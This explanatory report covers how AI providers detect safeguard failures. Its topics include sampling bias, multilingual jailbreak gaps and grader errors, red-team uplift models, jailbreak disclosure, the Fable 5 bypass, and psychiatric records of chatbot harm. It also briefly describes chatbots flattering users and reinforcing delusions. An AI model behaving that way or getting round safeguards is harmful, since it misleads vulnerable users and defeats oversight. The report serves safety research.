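Williams and colleagues report results by kind of failure, model and week, but not by user group, such as age, language or country. Their study therefore does not show whether the forecasts are as accurate for teenagers as for adults, or whether a failure appeared in one group before others.

The study used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. It is off by default for the business and education plans and for companies that build on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. The study also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use through ChatGPT Enterprise or other companies' products. It may therefore miss a student who uses a university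 account, a patient who uploads a test result, and someone who opens a Temporary Chat because they fear a violent partner.

These exclusions can bias a forecast without making it look inaccurate. Suppose 0.15% of users discuss suicide, and 30% of them opt out of sharing data, compared with 10% of everyone else. They would make up only about 0.12% of the users in the sample. OpenAI applies the same exclusions to the real conversations it uses to check the forecast, so the forecast and observed rates could match perfectly and both be too low. Grader errors can go unnoticed for the same reason. A grader that fails to recognise dangerous advice in Swahili will miss it both before and after the release.

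Changes to privacy settings can also change the sample. For example, OpenAI's switch to including linked teenagers' conversations by default could raise these teenagers' share of the sample, changing the measured failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

Past conversations also cannot represent people who have not arrived yet. If a company launches a chatbot for children, its old conversations with adults show little about what a nine-year-old will ask. The problem is smaller when some members of the group already use the product. Suppose the forecast is 50 failures per 100,000 replies for a group that makes up 1% of use, and 10 for everyone else. The overall forecast is 10.4. If the provider expects the group to grow to 5% after the launch, it can recalculate:

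0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 10 = 12

This assumes the newcomers will behave like the group's existing members. Teenagers who join because their school recommends a chatbot may use it quite differently from those who found it themselves.

Even the same users might have written different messages to a different model. For example, a user might believe they have discovered a new law of physics. If the old model raised doubts in each of its first 20 replies, the user may be less certain by the 21st message. A more flattering model might have convinced them by then to quit their job, but the simulation includes only one of its replies, after 20 sceptical ones. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several replies. But they judged this by overall failure rates, which would barely change if the problem affected only a few people in very long conversations.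 Their 20 categories also do not include general flattery, the fault that OpenAI missed in April 2025, so the audit for new misbehaviour would have to find it.

Most of these failures are also so rare that they are hard to measure in small groups. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For a small group, the lowest measurable rate is much higher. If a group accounts for 1% of use, a random sample of 200,000 conversations contains about 2,000 of its conversations. If none of the replies fail, the rule of three puts the group's failure rate below 3/2,000, or 150 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, only four of the 20 overall failure rates were higher than that, and all four involved dishonesty. Unsafe help with self-harm occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. Even if it were three times as common in the group, the group's 2,000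 conversations would contain about 0.2 cases on average.

OpenAI would need about 270,000 conversations from the group to expect ten such replies at the overall rate. It could collect them through stratified sampling, and because a model does the grading, the larger sample would mainly require more computing power rather than more reviewers. But a grader that wrongly failed 5 of every 100,000 safe replies would produce more false positives than real failures.

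## Safeguards across languages

A provider's own logs make it easier to group users by language than by any other characteristic. OpenAI has to infer a user's age from indirect clues, but software can usually recognise a language from the message itself. Safeguards often work less well outside English, though not in every model or for every kind of harm. The automated graders that check safeguards can fail in the same languages, so a failing safeguard can appear to work.

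### Why a safeguard may work only in English

Models learn from far more English than any other language, so a model may answer a dangerous request in Zulu that it would refuse in English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. They also cite a 2024 study in which prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful answers, even when users were not trying to defeat the safeguards.

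Developers often train multilingual classifiers on machine translations of English examples. A classifier trained this way may recognise the dictionary word for a drug but not the slang people use. It can also flag harmless messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual classifier, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the danger score. A classifier with this fault might block a recipe because it is written in Thai.

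Sabadin and colleagues argue that classifiers both miss harm and raise false alarms because they judge a message's wording instead of what it does. An adult stranger who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old girl may be grooming her, while an older brother who sends her the same message may be planning a surprise present. People ask for secrecy in every language, but the phrases differ, so a classifier that has learned the English ones may miss the others. Sabadin and colleagues have not yet tested whether a classifier designed to recognise behaviour would do better.

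Crisis referrals also depend on facts that a model may not have. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of chatbots in mental health crises, warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress. A model can't choose the right number from the language alone, because a message in Spanish could come from Madrid, Bogotá or Los Angeles.

Developers have little crisis data in many languages. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents a suicide-risk classifier for calls in Levantine Arabic, the first that its researchers know of. It also mentions a helpline that answers in Hebrew and Arabic, though the published analysis used only the Hebrew chats.

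### How Clio finds missed conversations

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) to find problems that nobody had thought to test for, without having staff read everyone's conversations. A model summarises each conversation in one or two English sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. It also records attributes such as the conversation's language. Software then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and groups nearby summaries into clusters. Finally, a model names each cluster, such as "Assist with high school math homework", and sorts the clusters into broader categories.

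When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by its safety classifiers. It randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from October and November 2024, and a model scored each from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). Anthropic then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

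Clusters with high scores but few flags suggested missed cases. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic prohibits, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A missing flag does not mean the user received harmful content, because the model may have refused. Clusters with low scores but many flags suggested false alarms. These included requests for help with CVs, which contain a lot of personal information, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

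Tamkin and colleagues do not break these mistakes down by language. Their method could also miss a failure shared by the scoring model and the classifier. If both fail to detect a threat in Amharic, the score and the flag rate will both be low, and the cluster will look harmless. The researchers found a correlation of 0.84 between the model's scores and human scores for 200 conversations, but this does not show how well the model scores conversations in any particular language.

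In Anthropic's tests across 15 languages, Clio assigned conversations to the right topic 95% of the time in English and at least 92% of the time in each of the others, including Georgian and Armenian. But Anthropic's model Claude had written these conversations, and they covered only harmless subjects. For invented conversations on harmful subjects, accuracy was 84% overall.

Clio's language labels are also broad. Its model is instructed to record "Arabic" instead of a particular dialect, so a failure limited to one dialect could go unnoticed in the average for all Arabic speakers.

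### What a minimum group size can hide

Small clusters can reveal people's identities. If Anthropic published a cluster about a few members of a small religious congregation who had asked about divorce, their neighbours might guess who they were. A minimum cluster size reduces this risk but can also hide a small group for whom a safeguard has begun to fail.

Suppose a provider analyses 250,000 conversations, each from a different user. One thousand are in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and 2% of the conversations in every language concern suicide. The chatbot gives a useless helpline number in half of these conversations in Tigrinya, but in only 1% of them in other languages:

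| | Conversations about suicide | Useless helpline numbers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All other languages | 4,980 | 50 | 1% |
| Total | 5,000 | 60 | 1.2% |

Clio groups conversations by their English summaries, so it would probably put the Tigrinya conversations in the same clusters as the others. The overall failure rate would be 1.2% instead of 1%, which could easily be chance. Splitting the figures by language would reveal the problem, but Anthropic also suppresses combinations of categories, such as suicide and Tigrinya, that contain too few users.

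*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. With that minimum, the provider would have to suppress the Tigrinya row. It would need 625,000 conversations across all languages to expect 50 about suicide in Tigrinya. If it analysed 250,000 a month and combined the results, it would reach that total in the third month. With a minimum of 200, it would need ten months.

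The provider may also have to hide other figures, because readers could otherwise work out the missing row by subtracting all the other languages' figures from the total. The provider could shorten the delay by sampling more conversations in Tigrinya, since 2,500 of them would include about 50 on suicide.

Anthropic does not apply the minimum in its own safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The minimum therefore hinders researchers more than it hinders Anthropic's safety team. But even without it, Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

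Anthropic has since given outside researchers access to results from the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose questions for Claude to answer about some 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received descriptions and counts but no conversations. Anthropic redacted or removed 2 to 3% of the clusters it reviewed, including descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards.

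Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results but could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and in response Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies. That would protect privacy better but make problems in small language groups even harder for outsiders to detect.

The company also warns that the tool can exaggerate problems. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the tool will report a fault even where there was none, so the company recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

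### Testing ten languages at once

Evaluators can avoid these privacy limits by writing the prompts themselves. An international network of government AI safety institutes did so in an exercise completed by February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another model judged the answers, and people checked its judgments.

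On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Safeguards against jailbreaks were generally the weakest. Against one model, attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the share of acceptable answers was lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. French and English differed by only about 1% overall, but both models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on private information and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections.

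Some unsafe answers differed from the English ones by only a detail. When a user asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding direct contact and reporting the neighbour. The Farsi answer was similar but advised talking to the neighbour.

The results are a rough guide to how people in these countries would fare. The institutes analysed one run per language and had few annotators, including only one for Farsi. They translated prompts into formal Farsi, although people may write to chatbots much less formally. The models also often replied in the wrong language, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

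### When the grader fails too

The judge model was especially unreliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers. The Japanese team compared their own judgements with the model's for 400 answers from each of the two models under test:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable answers, according to the judge model | 41 (10%) | 11 (2.8%) |
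| Judge model's sensitivity | 51% | 37% |

Every answer the judge flagged as unacceptable was unacceptable, so its positive predictive value was 100%. But it missed so many other unacceptable answers that the safeguards looked two to three times as reliable as they were. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the real gap could be larger.

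Across the exercise, disagreements arose most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. Vij and colleagues also describe errors specific to particular languages. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only when they came at the beginning, but the models often explained themselves before refusing. In Kiswahili, it marked some safe answers as unsafe, which shows that a judge's errors can also make a safeguard look worse than it is.

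These errors can hide a difference between languages. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful in English and 18% in Japanese. If the grader recognises 90% of the harmful English answers but only 50% of the Japanese ones, the measured failure rate will be 9% in both languages. The provider would conclude that the safeguard works equally well in both.

Measuring the grader's sensitivity in each language takes many human-labeled answers. Even with 81 harmful Japanese answers, the 95% confidence interval for the grader's sensitivity runs from about 40% to 61%. If only 1% of answers were harmful, people would have to read about 8,000 to find that many.

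Automated graders most need human checking in languages with little data, where reviewers are hardest to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, notes that the shortage of experts makes automated grading especially tempting in these languages, even though it is less consistent there.

In its next joint exercise, the network used two judge models instead of one, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Adding a second judge helps only if it detects problems that the first one misses.

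### What newer studies found

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages, counting Hindi in Latin letters as one. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two current multilingual safety classifiers. Using hateful messages and harmless ones that looked similar, the researchers measured how often each system gave the hateful message a higher danger score. Guessing would score 50%. They compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

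The systems did worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but their performance remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

Sabadin and colleagues also found that a system can appear fairest in the language it understands worst if evaluators report only false alarms. For example, a classifier that flags 1% of both harmful and harmless messages in Arabic would raise very few false alarms but miss 99% of the harmful messages.

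The gap can be much smaller when developers train a classifier on the languages it will monitor. In *IndicGuard* (2026), a classifier for Indian languages judged users' messages correctly 87% of the time in English and 84 to 86% in Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi and Urdu. On chatbot answers, however, its accuracy was 79% in Kannada, compared with 87% in English. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that a classifier with 270 million parameters, trained on English and African languages, was competitive with larger systems, including one with 9 billion parameters.

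Chatbots are not always safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages. It found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

One possible reason is that a model cannot give useful help with a request it misunderstands. In the joint exercise, a model told to avoid discussing space travel received a coded question in French about the first crewed moon landing mission. It wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country, and so passed the test. This protection could disappear when a model improves. A provider that upgrades a model's Amharic should therefore repeat its safety tests in Amharic, even if the safeguards have not changed.

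### Early or late warnings

None of these studies followed a failure over time, so they do not show how much earlier it appeared in one language than in another. A small language group could in principle give an early signal if an update increases failures more in that language than in English. But the provider will miss the increase if it has few conversations in the language, a poor grader and nobody who can read the answers.

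Under these conditions, signals from small language communities are more likely to arrive late. Sabadin and colleagues cite two reports on serious cases involving social media, both published after the harm had occurred. An assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. A 2023 report by Amnesty International found that the moderation systems of Meta, Facebook's owner, had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia.

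A provider can get earlier warnings by sending the same set of prompts in each language every week, regardless of how many people speak the language. If a provider sends 200 prompts in Amharic and an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 15%, reviewers should find about 30 failures instead of 10, an increase of more than six standard deviations.

Even a poor grader could detect this change if its sensitivity stayed the same. If it detected only half of the failures, it would report about 15 instead of 5, which is still more than four standard deviations above the baseline. But an update that makes the model add warnings to harmful answers could lower the grader's sensitivity and hide the increase, so people would still need to read some of the answers.

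Local speakers also need to help write the tests, because translated prompts can miss the ways people actually ask for help. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a web page from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes a challenge in late 2024 in which more than 350 people across nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. But recruitment is harder for the smallest languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in seven African languages, excludes languages for which its developers could not reliably recruit and check annotators, and acknowledges that its results may therefore underestimate the problem.

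Monitoring real conversations in Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters may give better early warning of safeguard faults than monitoring the smallest languages. Classifiers handle both badly, and each has enough speakers to supply many conversations and reviewers. But a fault in Tigrinya may never appear in either, so a provider that serves Tigrinya speakers also needs regular tests in Tigrinya.

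## What adversarial users reveal about misuse safeguards

Unlike a user who receives a useless helpline number, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon has a reason to hide a safeguard's failure from the provider. They won't complain when the safeguard fails, and they may open several accounts or disguise their requests as ordinary work. These users are also so rare that a random sample of conversations will probably miss them. Once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it, so a safeguard that worked at first may stop hardly anyone within days.

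A provider therefore needs to know how often its safeguards fail and how hard they are to get past. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

### From testers' hours to estimated harm

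The example concerns novices who work alone, have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Paid testers, known as a red team, try to get the answers from the protected model. The developer records how many hours they need. The testers earn a bonus for succeeding, and they own no shares in the company because a shareholder might prefer to fail.

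Account bans complicate the measurement because testers who keep losing their accounts get little testing done. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, records when it would have banned each tester, and adds the time needed to get a new account after each ban, which a separate team measures. Suppose a tester gets 10 answers in 20 hours and would have lost three accounts. If replacing an account takes 10 hours, the total time is 50 hours, or 5 hours per answer instead of 2.

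An "uplift model" then converts this effort into expected harm per year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with the protected model and again with no model, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

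Safeguards reduce p(t) by using up the attacker's time. Suppose each day of useful work with the model costs another day of getting past its safeguards. Four months with the protected model then give the same chance of success as two months with an unprotected one. With invented numbers, the chances of success might be:

| Time spent | Attempts per year | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
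|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 20 | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 months | 10 | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes | | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

If each success does $50 million of damage, the unprotected model adds 1.8 successes and $90 million of expected harm a year. The protected model adds 0.2 successes and $10 million. With a threshold of $20 million, the developer could release the protected model but not the unprotected one.

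The result is sensitive to how much effort a bypass takes. If a new trick halves the time spent on evasion, the added harm increases from $10 million to about $37 million, assuming the chance of success rises steadily between the times in the table. The result also depends on figures that experts have to estimate, such as the number of attempts. Doubling that number would bring the example exactly to its threshold.

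Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

- Novices cannot succeed in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards do not change which requests people make or their order.
- People need a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

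They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can set the model up to overestimate risk. But too much caution would produce false alarms. The assumption of independence is especially doubtful here, since one attacker's discovery can help all the others.

### How much time the provider has

In the safety case, testing continues after release. Testers may spend months looking for weaknesses, search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. The developer also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, a period that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

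To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, makes the safeguards useless on a set date. Harm rises after a delay, because people still need time to carry out their plans. With the example's settings, the estimated risk crosses the threshold after three months, so if a fix takes one month, the provider has up to two months to notice the jailbreak. But some harms take only a few days to carry out, and the paper leaves open how to handle them.

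The simulation assumes that every attacker has the jailbreak on the first day, which probably overstates how fast it would spread. It also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which could understate the harm. In the invented example, complete failure of the safeguards adds $90 million of harm a year. If news of the jailbreak also doubles the number of attempts, the added harm rises to $195 million a year.

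### Who finds a bypass first

Paid testers can find a bypass before anyone outside has access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort varied widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to bypass the later one's. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

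The 7-hour figure applies to one well-defended subject in one system. AISI found safeguards on other subjects much easier to bypass, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. The hours experts need to find a jailbreak may also become a poor measure of difficulty as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

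Testing is most useful if the developer can fix what testers find. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to fix its product, policy enforcement and classifiers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Both organizations had extensive access that an ordinary researcher would not get.

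Bounty hunters bring a wider range of skills than a small team of testers. AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre consider bounties potentially useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But a bounty that receives no reports is hard to interpret unless the provider knows how long people tried. If participants spend 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the rule of three suggests, with 95% confidence, that similar participants would find fewer than one per 670 hours. If they spend 30 hours, the upper limit is one per 10 hours. Both figures assume that people report what they find.

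*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), written by two researchers who test AI safeguards, argues that the current reporting system discourages researchers from reporting jailbreaks to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Given these options, many researchers publish on X instead.

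Public posts can appear within days of a release, but they are less reliable. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that a researcher claimed to have broken the model's safety controls soon after its June 2026 launch. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its safety classifiers. Posts also favour failures that are easy to produce. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, explains that developers protect some subjects much better than others, so a model can look robust in the developer's report and still produce toxic text that people quickly post online.

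Banned accounts provide evidence about real users rather than testers. In the safety case, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and then a ban, so a user is banned only after several attempts. Bans also miss anyone whose trick fools the classifier. Suppose 100 people a week try to misuse a model, and the provider catches and bans 95% of them. If half switch to a new trick that the provider catches only 5% of the time, bans fall from 95 to 50. The provider might believe that misuse has nearly halved, although the number of people who succeed has risen from 5 to 50.

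Investigators can start with one banned account and look for others with similar wording or payment details. This is part of what companies call threat intelligence. This method can reveal who is misusing a model and why, but only if investigators have detected at least one member of the group.

Other companies can also warn a developer about a jailbreak, since the same one may work on several models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an agreement to share such information. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that bounty agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also affects it.

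The best way to compare these sources would be to follow the same bypasses through all of them and record when each one gave a signal. AISI's tests and the companies' accounts do not allow that, so the timings below are mostly inferences from how each source works:

| Source | Earliest signal | Reliability | Who or what it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Before release | High, because they can demonstrate the bypass | Methods beyond their skills, languages or budget |
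| Bounty hunters | When the programme opens | High once the provider reproduces the result | People who reject the terms or prefer to sell |
| Public forums | Days after release | Low until someone checks the claim | Private groups and people who only read |
| Banned accounts | After repeated suspicious requests | Evidence of real use, mixed with false alarms | Anyone the classifier does not recognise |
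| Other companies | When they decide to share | Often high, but severity may differ between products | Faults found only in one company's product |

A provider can use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many bypasses neither has found, as CDC did with missed vaccine cases. Suppose testers find 20 bypasses, bounty hunters find 15, and 5 appear on both lists. If the searches were independent, there would be about 60 in total:

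20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the two groups found 30, so another 30 would remain. The real number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

### A true signal of disputed importance

Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to decide what a bypass means. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of events. The company released the model on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users regained access on 1 July.

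Anthropic accepts that the bypass worked but disputes its importance. When the company tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, many found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration. By this account, an attacker gained almost nothing from the bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says government researchers also found its safeguards extremely strong.

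The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests from ordinary programmers more often.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall as other tools improve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale, but object that developers currently grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished rules, and have reason to understate severity.

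A provider can often respond more selectively than by suspension. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, and the removal of individual features or uses, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. A provider can apply the milder measures while it checks a doubtful signal. But it can restrict particular users only if it can identify them, and Anthropic could not identify foreign nationals.

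### Whether a bypass spreads like an infection

People can pass a bypass on to others, whereas a faulty update reaches all users at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Jailbreaks therefore spread more like an epidemic than the problems in the other AI cases, which suggests monitoring the people who discover and share them. Like Harvard's well-connected students, these people are more exposed, so they encounter new jailbreaks early. Most may not plan any harm, but their discoveries can still help someone who does.

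The rate of spread would be how fast the number of people using a bypass grows. Suppose 10 people use one and the number doubles every three days. After six days, 40 people use it, and after 30 days, the response time in the safety case, about 10,000 do. A provider that fixes the problem in the first week can therefore prevent most of the spread.

Bypasses spread differently from infections in important ways. A fix can stop a bypass for everyone on the same day, whereas people recover from influenza one at a time. Thousands of people can learn about a bypass immediately from one popular post, without a chain of contacts. People with a valuable bypass also have reason to keep it secret, because publicity would lead the provider to fix it, so forums may show mainly the bypasses that matter least. A person planning a serious attack might read the forums for months without posting, and a map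 of who talks to whom would not include them.

Published measures come close to showing how fast a bypass spreads, but none gives a rate. AISI measures the time needed to find a bypass. Anthropic's scale rates how easily someone could obtain one, with the highest score for techniques that are already public, but does not count how many people have done so. Clymer and colleagues assume that everyone gets the jailbreak at once instead of estimating how fast it spreads.

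A provider could use its own records to estimate how fast a bypass spreads. After learning about a bypass, it could search stored conversations for earlier uses and count the accounts that used it each day. If the number rose from 20 to 80 in six days, the doubling time would be three days. Investigators would have to combine accounts that belong to the same person and exclude testers. They would also need to distinguish copying from independent discovery. Nearly identical wording would suggest that people had copied the bypass from each other or from the same post.

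### What a provider can see in each setting

A provider's ability to make that estimate depends on how people reach the model. In a consumer app, the provider can usually connect a conversation to an account, look for repeated attempts and ban the user. A ban has little effect if a new account takes two minutes to create. Checking customers' identities makes bans harder to evade, but the checks also apply to customers who have done nothing wrong.

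Many other people use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests. The developer may see only that company's account. If one attacker sends 20 harmful requests through a coding tool that sends a million, those requests make up 0.002% of the account's traffic. In a personal account with 50 requests, they would make up 40%. Banning the coding tool would stop the attacker but cut off all its other users. The tool's maker could instead label each user's requests with a unique code, so that the developer can spot a pattern without learning anyone's name. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts specify in advance which restrictions the developer may impose.

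Some business customers do not allow the developer to keep their data. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but the developer cannot connect it with requests from the previous week or search for early uses of a newly discovered bypass. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned system that would store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Until it is available, eligible customers can use the model without data retention. This system could preserve the history needed for an investigation, but patterns across customers may be harder to compare if each customer controls its own records.

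Developers of open-weight models have no logs to search and cannot fix a bypass in copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Removing dangerous information from the training data may help. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked in open-weight protein models, but that the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

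Open-weight models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards matter. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Software companies can use that gap to repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards.

The uplift calculation can become misleading once an open model matches the closed model's ability. In the invented example, attackers with no model succeed 0.3 times a year. If an unprotected open model of the same ability becomes available, that baseline rises to 2.1. The closed model then adds almost no harm, even if its safeguards fail completely, because attackers can already use the open one. A provider that monitors only its own product would see its estimated risk fall below the threshold and record an improvement, even though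 the total number of successful attacks had risen sevenfold.

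## Reports from clinics, the public and the law

Evidence of some harms has to come from clinics, members of the public and regulators, and most of it arrives late and incomplete. A provider's conversation logs do not include a user's hospital admission the week after a conversation, or a complaint from a woman whose photograph a stranger altered with a chatbot.

### Chatbots in psychiatric records

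Aarhus University's *New research* describes how the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues looked for such harm in Danish medical records. They searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, generated by ChatGPT. The notes came from the files of 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025.

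The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes on 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as easing loneliness or making sense of symptoms.

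These figures do not give a rate of harm. Dividing 38 by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07%, but that denominator includes people who never used a chatbot, and the 38 leave out everyone whose chatbot use went unrecorded. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "an AI". Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30%, more than 400 times as much. That is probably too high, because a doctor has more reason to record chatbot use that seems to be reinforcing a delusion than ordinary use.

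The study also does not prove that chatbots caused the harm. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the night writing to ChatGPT, so heavy use can be a symptom of the illness. Nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

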